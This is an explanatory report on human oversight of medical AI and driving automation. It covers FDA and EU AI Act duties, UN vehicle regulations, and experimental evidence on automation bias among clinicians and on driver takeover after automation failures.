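Safety impact follows the severity scale of ISO 26262, and controllability is not rated separately. This is prudent because an attacker can choose when to attack, but it also lets a carmaker complete the analysis without considering what the driver would notice. *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions* (Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2026) proposes that risk assessments also include effects on trust and perceived safety. That would cover passengers who are unhurt but never ride again, though it wouldn't show whether a driver could stop an attack.

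IMDRF's medical categories have no rating for attacks. The 2014 framework discusses information security separately, so a stroke program that an intruder could easily alter falls into the same category as a well-protected one.

### What FDA expects of clinicians and manufacturers

In the United States, a clinician's opportunity to check the software helps decide whether it counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29 to replace a version only three weeks old, explains the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

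1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyze medical images or certain signals and patterns, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets her review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

The stroke program fails the first criterion, so it remains a device even if a specialist can easily check its output. A program that recommends doses from a patient's record might meet all four criteria if it shows how it reached each dose. The FDA would then not review it as a device, so the doctor's own check would matter more. But the fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a manufacturer could meet it without measuring how many wrong doses doctors catch.

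Lawyers disagree about how FDA treats urgent decisions. According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, FDA dropped its discussion of time pressure and automation bias from the third criterion, which leaves more software outside the device rules. An analysis in the National Law Review adds that FDA now considers time pressure and the level of automation under the fourth criterion. Software for urgent decisions would then no longer fail automatically, but it may still fail if users have no time to review its reasoning. This second reading seems better because it accounts for both changes. The guidance describes FDA's current thinking and is not legally binding.

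When software is a medical device, most duties fall on the manufacturer. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommended that labeling explain the model's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations in terms that suit the user. It also listed attacks for manufacturers to consider, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to evade the model.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on February 3, covers security design, labeling and what manufacturers should submit before sale. It also addresses the legal requirements for "cyber devices", the trade magazine 24x7 reports. FDA recommends telling users how a device responds to a security event and how it will notify them. If a manufacturer leaves users to manage a security risk, FDA wants it to consider testing whether they can. A nurse who must disconnect an infusion pump after an alert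 should therefore get to try this in a usability test before having to do it during an attack.

### The EU AI Act in hospitals

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider*, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, and on the *deployer*, who uses it professionally. Deployers include hospitals but not private drivers.

The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that AI-enabled medical devices remain subject to the Act's high-risk rules after this year's reforms if device law requires an outside body to assess them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the reforms and has been in force since July 27, 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. The high-risk rules for uses listed in the Act's Annex III,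 such as AI in recruitment, start on December 2, 2027.

The table applies the main articles to the stroke program and to lane keeping in a private car.

| Article | Duty | Stroke program in a hospital | Lane keeping in a private car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers support the AI literacy of their staff | Already applies | Does not apply |
| 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it | From August 2028 | Not directly |
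| 15 | The provider makes the system accurate, robust and secure, including against poisoned training data and adversarial examples | From August 2028 | Not directly |
| 26 | The deployer follows the instructions, gives oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act, monitors the system and suspends it if it presents a risk | From August 2028 | Does not apply |

Until 2028, Article 4 is the Act's main requirement for hospitals regarding the people who use the stroke program, and the European Union has just weakened it. Hospitals must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A lecture on automation bias might be enough, even if it doesn't help anyone detect more errors.

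A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a model before August 2, 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy the stroke program in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

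The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where medical device law and other product law already protect people equally well. It may then limit Articles 14 and 15 for those products, but not Article 26. A hospital might therefore have to assign a trained supervisor to a program even though different rules govern how the program is designed for supervision.

Under another change, products that meet certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will count as meeting the security requirements of Article 15. But that act excludes medical devices and type-approved cars, so neither the stroke program nor the lane-keeping system can qualify this way.

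### The AI Act and UN rules for cars

The AI Act hardly applies to cars. It lists the EU's vehicle approval laws in Section B of Annex I. High-risk systems covered by that section are subject only to the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing, some closing provisions and, in certain cases, a few articles on regulatory test environments. The closing provisions require the Commission to take the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Vehicle law could therefore later include oversight and security requirements, but Article 26 is not among the requirements the Commission must consider.

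The Omnibus's new definition of a safety component excludes AI that serves only convenience but includes AI whose failure would endanger people. Lane keeping is therefore a safety component even if the carmaker sells it as a comfort feature, though this classification has little practical effect for cars.

Drivers' duties come from national traffic law and from UN regulations, which the EU and many other countries use to approve vehicles. The United States doesn't take part in that system.

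UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems. The car must monitor the driver and, if he looks away from the road, warn him within about five seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 150 meters. If he ignores further warnings, the system must bring the car to a controlled stop. Manufacturers must explain the system's limits to users and may not mislead them about what it can do. The regulation took effect in September 2024, and an amendment a year later allowed hands-free driving on motorways.

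UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping and has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h since 2023. The driver has to stay available, so the car checks for signs such as blinking and deliberate movement. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must keep driving for at least ten seconds (about 360 meters at 130 km/h) before it begins a stopping maneuver, unless a severe failure forces it to act sooner.

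UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have a system for managing cyber risks, and the vehicle to have measures to detect and prevent attacks, before the vehicle can get type approval. The manufacturer must also monitor its fleet and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes an owner being tricked into loading malware, but the regulation doesn't require manufacturers to teach drivers what an attack looks like or to build in a specific warning that one is under way. A driver may therefore be legally required to supervise a system even though no one is required to tell him what an attack on it would look like.

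### Whether human oversight protects anyone

Supporters of human oversight can point out that people often know things the software doesn't. A nurse may have heard that a patient skipped lunch, and a driver can see a police officer waving traffic around an accident. Someone also has to be able to stop a system when it fails in a way its designers didn't foresee, including when it faces a new kind of attack.

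Good design can make this work easier. In an example from the University of York, an insulin pump changes a patient's dosing scale with only 70% confidence that the change is right, and it displays a marker so the clinician knows which decision deserves attention.

Critics object that laws assign people a task without checking that they can do it. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He argued that these policies also make flawed software look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called a person put in this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly takes the blame, which protects the technology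 and its maker.

The lane-keeping driver fits her description well. He may have a second or two to correct a fault he has never seen before, yet he is legally the one driving. The specialist who receives stroke alerts has more time and can look at the scan, so it is fairer to expect her to catch errors. Experiments on clinicians given wrong advice show that she will still miss some.

Defenders can reply that newer laws divide responsibility between the user and others. The AI Act requires the provider to design systems for human oversight, and it makes the hospital, rather than the individual doctor, responsible for assigning that oversight to trained people and giving them the authority to carry it out. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by making the person in the driver's seat immune, once its rules are in effect, from prosecution for most offenses that arise from how an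 authorized car drives itself.

These are real improvements, but they address blame better than missed errors. Article 14 requires that the design let users "remain aware" of automation bias, but people can be aware of a tendency and still give in to it. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that a supervisor must be able to catch. Green proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies show evidence that people can oversee it. The 20-driver trial in ISO 26262 and the usability testing that FDA recommends are crude versions of this.

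A hospital could run a similar test before it relies on its specialists as a safeguard, giving them old scans, some with wrong or missing alerts, and counting how many errors they find in the time they normally have. To measure how well they detect attacks, it would also have to include altered scans, since those have their own detection rate.

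## Clinicians given wrong advice when no one is attacking

Researchers have already run tests like this on small groups of clinicians, without telling them which outputs were wrong. The planted errors imitate ordinary mistakes by medical software, such as misreading a shadow or missing a tumor.

### Two errors and how researchers provoke them

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which van Zyl (2026) explains in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. A *commission error* is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, and an *omission error* is failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A radiologist makes a commission error if the software marks a harmless shadow and she orders a biopsy against her own reading of the image. She makes an omission error if she misses an unmarked tumor that she would have found without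 the software.

To measure how much harm wrong advice does, researchers need to know how clinicians perform without advice. Suppose doctors diagnose 60% of a set of cases correctly alone, 80% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. Of the 40-point gap between right and wrong advice, 20 points are harm from the wrong advice and 20 are the benefit of the right advice. Two of the best-known experiments, one on mammograms and one on a language model, compared results only between right and wrong advice.

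Researchers also have to separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with radiology residents, counted an answer as automation bias only if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion.

### Mammograms with a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Categories 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 point to cancer. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

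| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Same, as a number out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiology society that published the study. The very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, resisted about twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced readers but still rated most of the 12 images wrongly. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too serious. On the researchers' measure of this bias, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

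Inexperienced mammogram readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a median of two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. A reader who rates the AI so far above themselves has good reason to accept its suggestion.

These percentages don't transfer directly to a hospital. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Inexperienced readers were about 60 percentage points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones, so the average loss of accuracy depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as they were among the last 40, the average loss is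 18 points. At an error rate of 5%, it would be 3 points.

Rare errors could also be harder to catch, as with the insulin pump whose good record made its failure hard to spot. The experiment may therefore overstate how often radiologists make mistakes in practice but understate how likely they are to accept any given wrong suggestion.

The scores don't show how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 images alone, so part of the 60-point gap may reflect help from the right suggestions. A wrong category also isn't always a wrong decision, since a 2 in place of a 1 still means benign. The 45.5% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only five very experienced readers. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can sway radiologists at every level of experience, but it gives little indication of how many patients this harms.

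### Cancers that the software missed

An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews tested omission errors. Ten readers from the breast-screening program of Britain's National Health Service each examined 60 cases twice, once with AI prompts and once without, with a break between the rounds. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

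The readers also looked at these cases less often and for shorter periods, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This suggests that some readers may have missed the tumor because they hardly looked at it, rather than because they examined it and wrongly dismissed it.

In the checking rule, the detection rate *d* depended on the user and her evidence. Here the same readers had a much lower detection rate on the same images once the software had given its opinion. A hospital that tested its radiologists without the software would expect them to miss 29 of every 100 such cancers, when they might miss 61 with it. The hospital should therefore measure their detection rate with the software running. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than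 readers would normally meet.

### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

A language model's advice is harder to check than a mark on an image, and doctors can choose whether to ask for it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025; protocol titled *Trust or Verify?*) tested what happens when some of this advice is wrong. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

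Half the doctors, chosen at random, received the model's recommendations unchanged. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in graded each doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

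These averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. The averages also include doctors who never saw the errors, because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on doctors who read a wrong recommendation may therefore have been larger.

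All the doctors had taken the AI course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. Wrong advice led to worse answers than right advice, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice. A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 doctors, and again planted errors in three of six cases. It was designed to test a warning cue and gave both groups the errors, so it can't compare wrong advice with no advice either.

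### Biased predictions in respiratory failure

Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues did measure how clinicians performed without AI. They surveyed hospital clinicians in 13 American states between April 2022 and January 2023 (The Hospitalist). Each clinician read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause (Gotkine, *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, 2023). Six of the cases came with an AI's predictions, which the researchers showed to some clinicians with explanations and to others without (PSNet's summary of the trial, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024).

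In Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a systematically biased one, meaning a model that is wrong in a regular way, for instance always for the same kind of patient. Compared with working alone, their accuracy rose by 4.4% when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3% when they saw the biased model's predictions, and adding explanations didn't prevent the harm.

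The biased model thus did more than twice as much harm as the standard model did good. If both effects carried over to a hospital ward, the harm would cancel the benefit once about 28% of cases received biased predictions (4.4 ÷ 15.7). This is only a rough guide, because the clinicians were judging cases in a survey and couldn't examine the patient, order another test or wait to see whether a treatment worked.

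### Autism referrals

A study of autism diagnosis provides much weaker evidence, although its main results look similar. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a program that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each judged four real cases, two with the program and two without. They were right 62.5% of the time when the program's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

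The second percentage rests on ten decisions, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The counts are more informative:

| | No program | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training not complete | 13 of 20 correct | 11 of 16 correct | 0 of 4 correct |
| Medical training complete | 15 of 22 correct | 9 of 16 correct | 4 of 6 correct |

Trainees got every case wrong when the program's suggestion was wrong, while trained clinicians did no worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones. Leroy and colleagues found this difference between the groups statistically significant. But the finding depends on four decisions by trainees, and the significance test treated all 42 decisions made with the program as independent, even though each clinician made two of them.

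Six of the ten decisions with a wrong suggestion concerned a child the researchers called River. They had mistakenly left a sentence in River's notes stating that the child had autism. The program suggested that River did not have autism, and four of the six clinicians who used it got the case wrong. But three of the six who judged River without the program also got it wrong, so the errors can't all be attributed to the program.

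### Experience and difficulty

The studies broadly agree that experience protects clinicians, but they differ on how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, which is a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

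False marks did not mislead the very experienced readers of brain scans, but wrong advice did mislead very experienced readers in the mammography experiment. The tasks may explain part of the difference. A reader can inspect a marked blood vessel and decide whether it bulges, but a BI-RADS category is harder to refute because it sums up an impression of the whole image. The groups of experts were also very small, with five people in the mammography study and apparently three in the aneurysm study.

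Expertise does not protect clinicians from wrong AI advice in every task. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. The same review describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but misled readers on hard cases. Clinicians can reject a wrong suggestion on an easy case because they already know the answer, but they have little to check it against on hard cases, where they most want help.

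### Time pressure and workload

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The AI improved their performance overall, but they showed an automation bias rate of 7%, which measures how often they abandoned a correct initial estimate after wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them more severe, because hurried experts relied more heavily on the wrong advice.

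The 7% isn't comparable with the percentages from the mammography experiment, because the pathologists had already formed an estimate before they saw the AI's, and the rate includes only changes from right to wrong. Still, it shows that trained people don't always follow wrong advice.

Other authors see a stronger effect of time pressure. Van Zyl cites reviews from 2025 that found that automation bias was more common when people had to decide quickly. Fan and colleagues likewise reported that people tended to follow AI under tight deadlines. The two views may be compatible if the effect depends on how short the time is, but a single pathology experiment can't settle this. In a Japanese trial, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, doctors had two minutes per case. Because every doctor had the same limit, the trial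 can't show what more time would have changed.

None of these experiments varied workload. Leroy and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that over-reliance gets worse in urgent settings where clinicians have a lot on their minds. That is plausible, but having a clinician read 40 mammograms in a quiet room doesn't test it.

### The order of advice, its source and the clinician's confidence

Dratsch and colleagues gave every reader ten correct suggestions first, so they couldn't measure how much this early run of good advice made readers careless about later suggestions. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of Alzheimer's diagnosis, reports that another team varied the order in which physicians saw right and wrong suggestions and found no effect on how readily they accepted later ones. Early good advice may therefore matter less than expected,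 at least in a short experiment, where the run is far shorter than it is for a doctor who has used a program for a year.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Much of what looks like automation bias could therefore be ordinary deference to a source that seems more knowledgeable. This matters for hospitals that plan to rely on a second doctor to catch software errors, because that doctor's wrong opinion can mislead too.

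Clinicians can't count on feeling unsure when the software is wrong. Participants in the autism study rated their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, at an average of 1.40 after wrong suggestions and 1.31 after right ones. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of software that recognizes genetic syndromes from faces, confidence fell slightly after wrong predictions and rose after right ones, but the estimates were very uncertain.

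*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why residents revised their mammogram readings after seeing the AI's output. When they changed a category, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often said they trusted it more than their first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI. In those cases, the AI may have reassured them without prompting them to look at the image again.

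### Whether anyone varied the stakes

None of these experiments compared the same kind of wrong advice under high and low stakes. The cases ranged from developmental referrals to respiratory failure, but the experiments also differed in difficulty, participants and software, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the stakes.

The checking rule predicts that clinicians will check more when an error would do more harm. The maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues support this, because over-reliance fell when correct answers paid more. If clinicians behave the same way, studies that use written cases, where no patient can be harmed, will overstate their over-reliance. But study participants know they are being tested, and they may be less tired and hurried than on a ward, which would make them more careful. The existing trials don't show which influence is stronger.

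Evidence from electrocardiograms suggests that clinicians sometimes accept wrong advice even when the risk to the patient gives them good reason to check it. These recordings of the heart's electrical activity usually come with an automated interpretation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs that control the heart rhythm or with blood thinners, which can cause bleeding.

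### Right advice that doctors don't use

Experiments with planted errors give a one-sided view, because most advice from good software is right and clinicians can also make mistakes by rejecting it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls the tendency to reject such advice algorithmic aversion. The trained clinicians in the autism study may have shown it. They were right in 9 of 16 cases when the program gave the right suggestion, a lower share than without the program.

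A larger trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, raises the same possibility. Fifty attending and resident physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so doctors who had simply copied its best answers would have done much better. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that clashed with their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions and received worse answers than the researchers did, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

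In another trial by Qazi's team, of 58 licensed physicians in Pakistan, those who used GPT-4o scored 71% on average, compared with 43% for those who used conventional resources, according to LUMS, the university where the team works. This gain of 28 percentage points is twice the average loss in the team's trial of flawed advice. The two trials used different participants and procedures, so the loss can't be subtracted from the gain, but the results illustrate why telling doctors to distrust the software would be a poor remedy.

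### What happens in deployed systems

The best evidence from practice is more favorable to AI than the reader experiments are. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening program to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists in the standard way. Sánchez reports that readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and that the reading workload fell by 44%.

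The trial found 1.55 *interval cancers*, those that come to light between screening rounds, per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. If radiologists with AI were overlooking many unmarked tumors, the rate with AI should have been higher. The statistical uncertainty still allows for an increase of up to 18%, and the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

These results don't contradict the eye-tracking study. Suppose software marks 90 of 100 cancers, and radiologists confirm 85% of those it marks but find only 39% of the other ten. They will detect about 80 cancers. If they would have found 74 without the software, it has helped overall, even though patients with unmarked tumors are worse off than before. The 90, the 85% and the 74 are invented, but the example shows how a successful program can have a serious problem with omission errors that the average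 detection rate doesn't reveal.

AI has shown a similar benefit in colonoscopy, along with a possible harm. In a trial of 685 patients, software that marks suspicious growths during the procedure raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI and examined by researchers in Poland, this share fell from 28.4% in the three months before their centers introduced such software to 22.4% in the three months after. The 19 doctors may have come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them. Sánchez notes that a change in the mix of patients or the season could also explain the drop.

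In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that specialists had adopted a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results are evidence against wholesale copying. They are weaker evidence on whether doctors accepted occasional wrong assessments, because a few of these would barely change the overall pattern of their notes.

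Individual clinicians may be unable to notice such errors. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that the program had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor on one ward would have noticed many of the false alerts, but someone had to count the patients who developed sepsis without an alert to find out how many cases the program was missing.

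## Drivers supervising automation that fails without an attack

Drivers get even less feedback on their supervision than those doctors do. If a car drifts toward the next lane and recenters itself while its driver is reading a message, he never learns that he missed an error. He will probably count the trip as more evidence that he can look away.

### How supervision decays

Suppose a commuter buys a car with Level 2 steering and speed control. In the first week he watches the road closely because he doesn't know what the system can handle. It handles everything he meets, so by the third month he is answering messages on the motorway and glancing up every few seconds. Then the car reaches roadworks where the old lane markings are still visible, and it follows them toward a barrier. He could have seen the cones from 200 meters away, but he looks up only when he feels the car move. He then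 has perhaps a second to work out where the car is heading, whether anyone is beside him, and whether to brake or steer. He jerks the wheel and swerves into the next lane.

Drivers become less alert partly because the automation is reliable. A car that failed every ten minutes would keep them alert, but they probably wouldn't want to use it.

*Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which drivers who trusted the automation more monitored it less. In the paper's own experiment, 30 people supervised a simulated car at 70 mph while searching for letters on a touchscreen. They earned one point for each completed search and lost 25 if they hit a stopped vehicle or the car had to brake at the last moment. When spoken messages told them about obstacles ahead, they trusted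 the car more and did better at the letter search. This is sensible if the messages are reliable. But in drives with messages, the car announced every obstacle, so the experiment didn't test the unannounced obstacles that would catch a driver who relied on the messages unprepared.

Making drivers look at the road helps, but it isn't enough to prevent crashes. In test-track experiments that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018, 76 people supervised a highly reliable car until it failed to avoid an obstacle. Twenty-one of them (28%) crashed, even though they were looking at the obstacle. In terms of situation awareness, they perceived the obstacle but seem to have wrongly expected the car to avoid it.

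### How long a takeover takes

In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels more than 80 meters. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were quicker when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a phone or doing a visual task.

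Drivers hurry when they have little time, so a quick takeover isn't always a good one. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which each extra second of warning added 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time. The table applies the middle of that range to a hypothetical driver who takes over 2.5 seconds after a four-second warning, in a car traveling at 100 km/h.

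| Warning before the obstacle | Takeover time | Time left to steer or brake | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 42 meters |
| 6 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 83 meters |
| 8 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 125 meters |
| 10 seconds | 4.0 seconds | 6.0 seconds | 167 meters |

The driver takes over most slowly when the warning is longest, but he then has four times as long to avoid the obstacle as with the shortest warning. A study that reports only takeover times could therefore make the safest condition look like the worst.

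Sun and colleagues studied what drivers do in the first seconds after they take over. They put 41 people, with an average age of 23, in a driving simulator built around a real car cockpit. The car drove itself at 100 km/h toward roadworks that blocked its lane, and requested a takeover 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds before reaching them. The driver had to brake and move into the next lane, where traffic was moving at about 80 km/h. Before the request, the driver was watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading a book. Each driver did this 32 times, which gave 1,312 takeovers.

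The analysis covered 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, reported as about 57.3% of all such cases. That implies roughly 349 collisions, or 27% of the takeovers. The drivers were young and rested, had practiced beforehand, and received a takeover request every time. Still, 27% isn't an estimate of the collision rate on a real road, because the scenario was deliberately difficult and nobody could get hurt.

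The study mainly aimed to predict bad takeovers early enough for the car to help. Sun and colleagues modeled a driver who misjudges distances, reacts strongly to objects that grow quickly in view, and acts after a delay of up to two seconds. The model adjusts these traits every fraction of a second to match the real driver's behavior. It predicted 80.5% of the 200 collisions at least one second ahead, compared with 12% for a version that assumed a nearly rational driver. Because every test case ended in a collision, the result doesn't show how often the model would raise a false alarm, which could cause an accident if the car took over braking from a driver who was coping well.

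### Failures without a warning

Drivers in these takeover experiments knew when to act, but after a silent failure the driver first has to notice that something is wrong.

Louw, Kuo and colleagues tested this with 30 drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds (*Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, 2019). NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks, such as using a phone. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph while the drivers kept their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. At six points in each of two 12-minute drives, the automation switched off and the steering wheel turned by 0.2 degrees, so the car began to drift very slightly. No alarm sounded. A symbol on the dashboard changed, but drivers had to look at it to see that the automation was off.

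In one drive, drivers read words aloud from roadside signs, which kept their eyes up. In the other, they also searched for arrows on a touchscreen and tried to beat a target score. The drivers all eventually noticed and responded to every failure in both drives, but with the touchscreen task they took significantly longer to take over and strayed out of their lane significantly more often.

Drivers caught every failure, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because Louw and colleagues had told them that the automation would fail, and it did so every few minutes. A driver who meets one dangerous error in several years would not be expecting it. However, the researchers also told participants not to look out for failures and to concentrate on the arrows, which may have made them less attentive than they would be in their own cars. The comparison between the two drives is more informative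 than the 100% detection rate, because the same people faced the same kind of failure in both.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, found that drivers' response times and how they corrected the car's path depended on how severe the steering failure was and how much else they had on their minds. A sharp swerve is easy to notice but leaves little time to correct it. Drivers have more time to correct a slow drift, but a busy driver may use most of it before noticing. The share of errors a driver catches in time, *d* in the checking rule, therefore varies with the type of fault, even in the same car.

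Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, distinguishes between failures that drivers can predict from external cues and failures that they can't. Worn lane markings are such a cue, but a software fault on a clear, well-marked road comes without one. Teaching drivers where the system works poorly should therefore help only with the predictable failures.

A driver may also wait to brake because he expects the car to do it. *Adaptive cruise control* adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, so he gets used to it braking for slower cars ahead, which he knows he has to do himself with ordinary cruise control. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and Forcolin, 2019) models how quickly drivers brake with each system, including when the adaptive one fails without warning. Such models help safety engineers, who often have to estimate drivers'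 reactions before a car exists.

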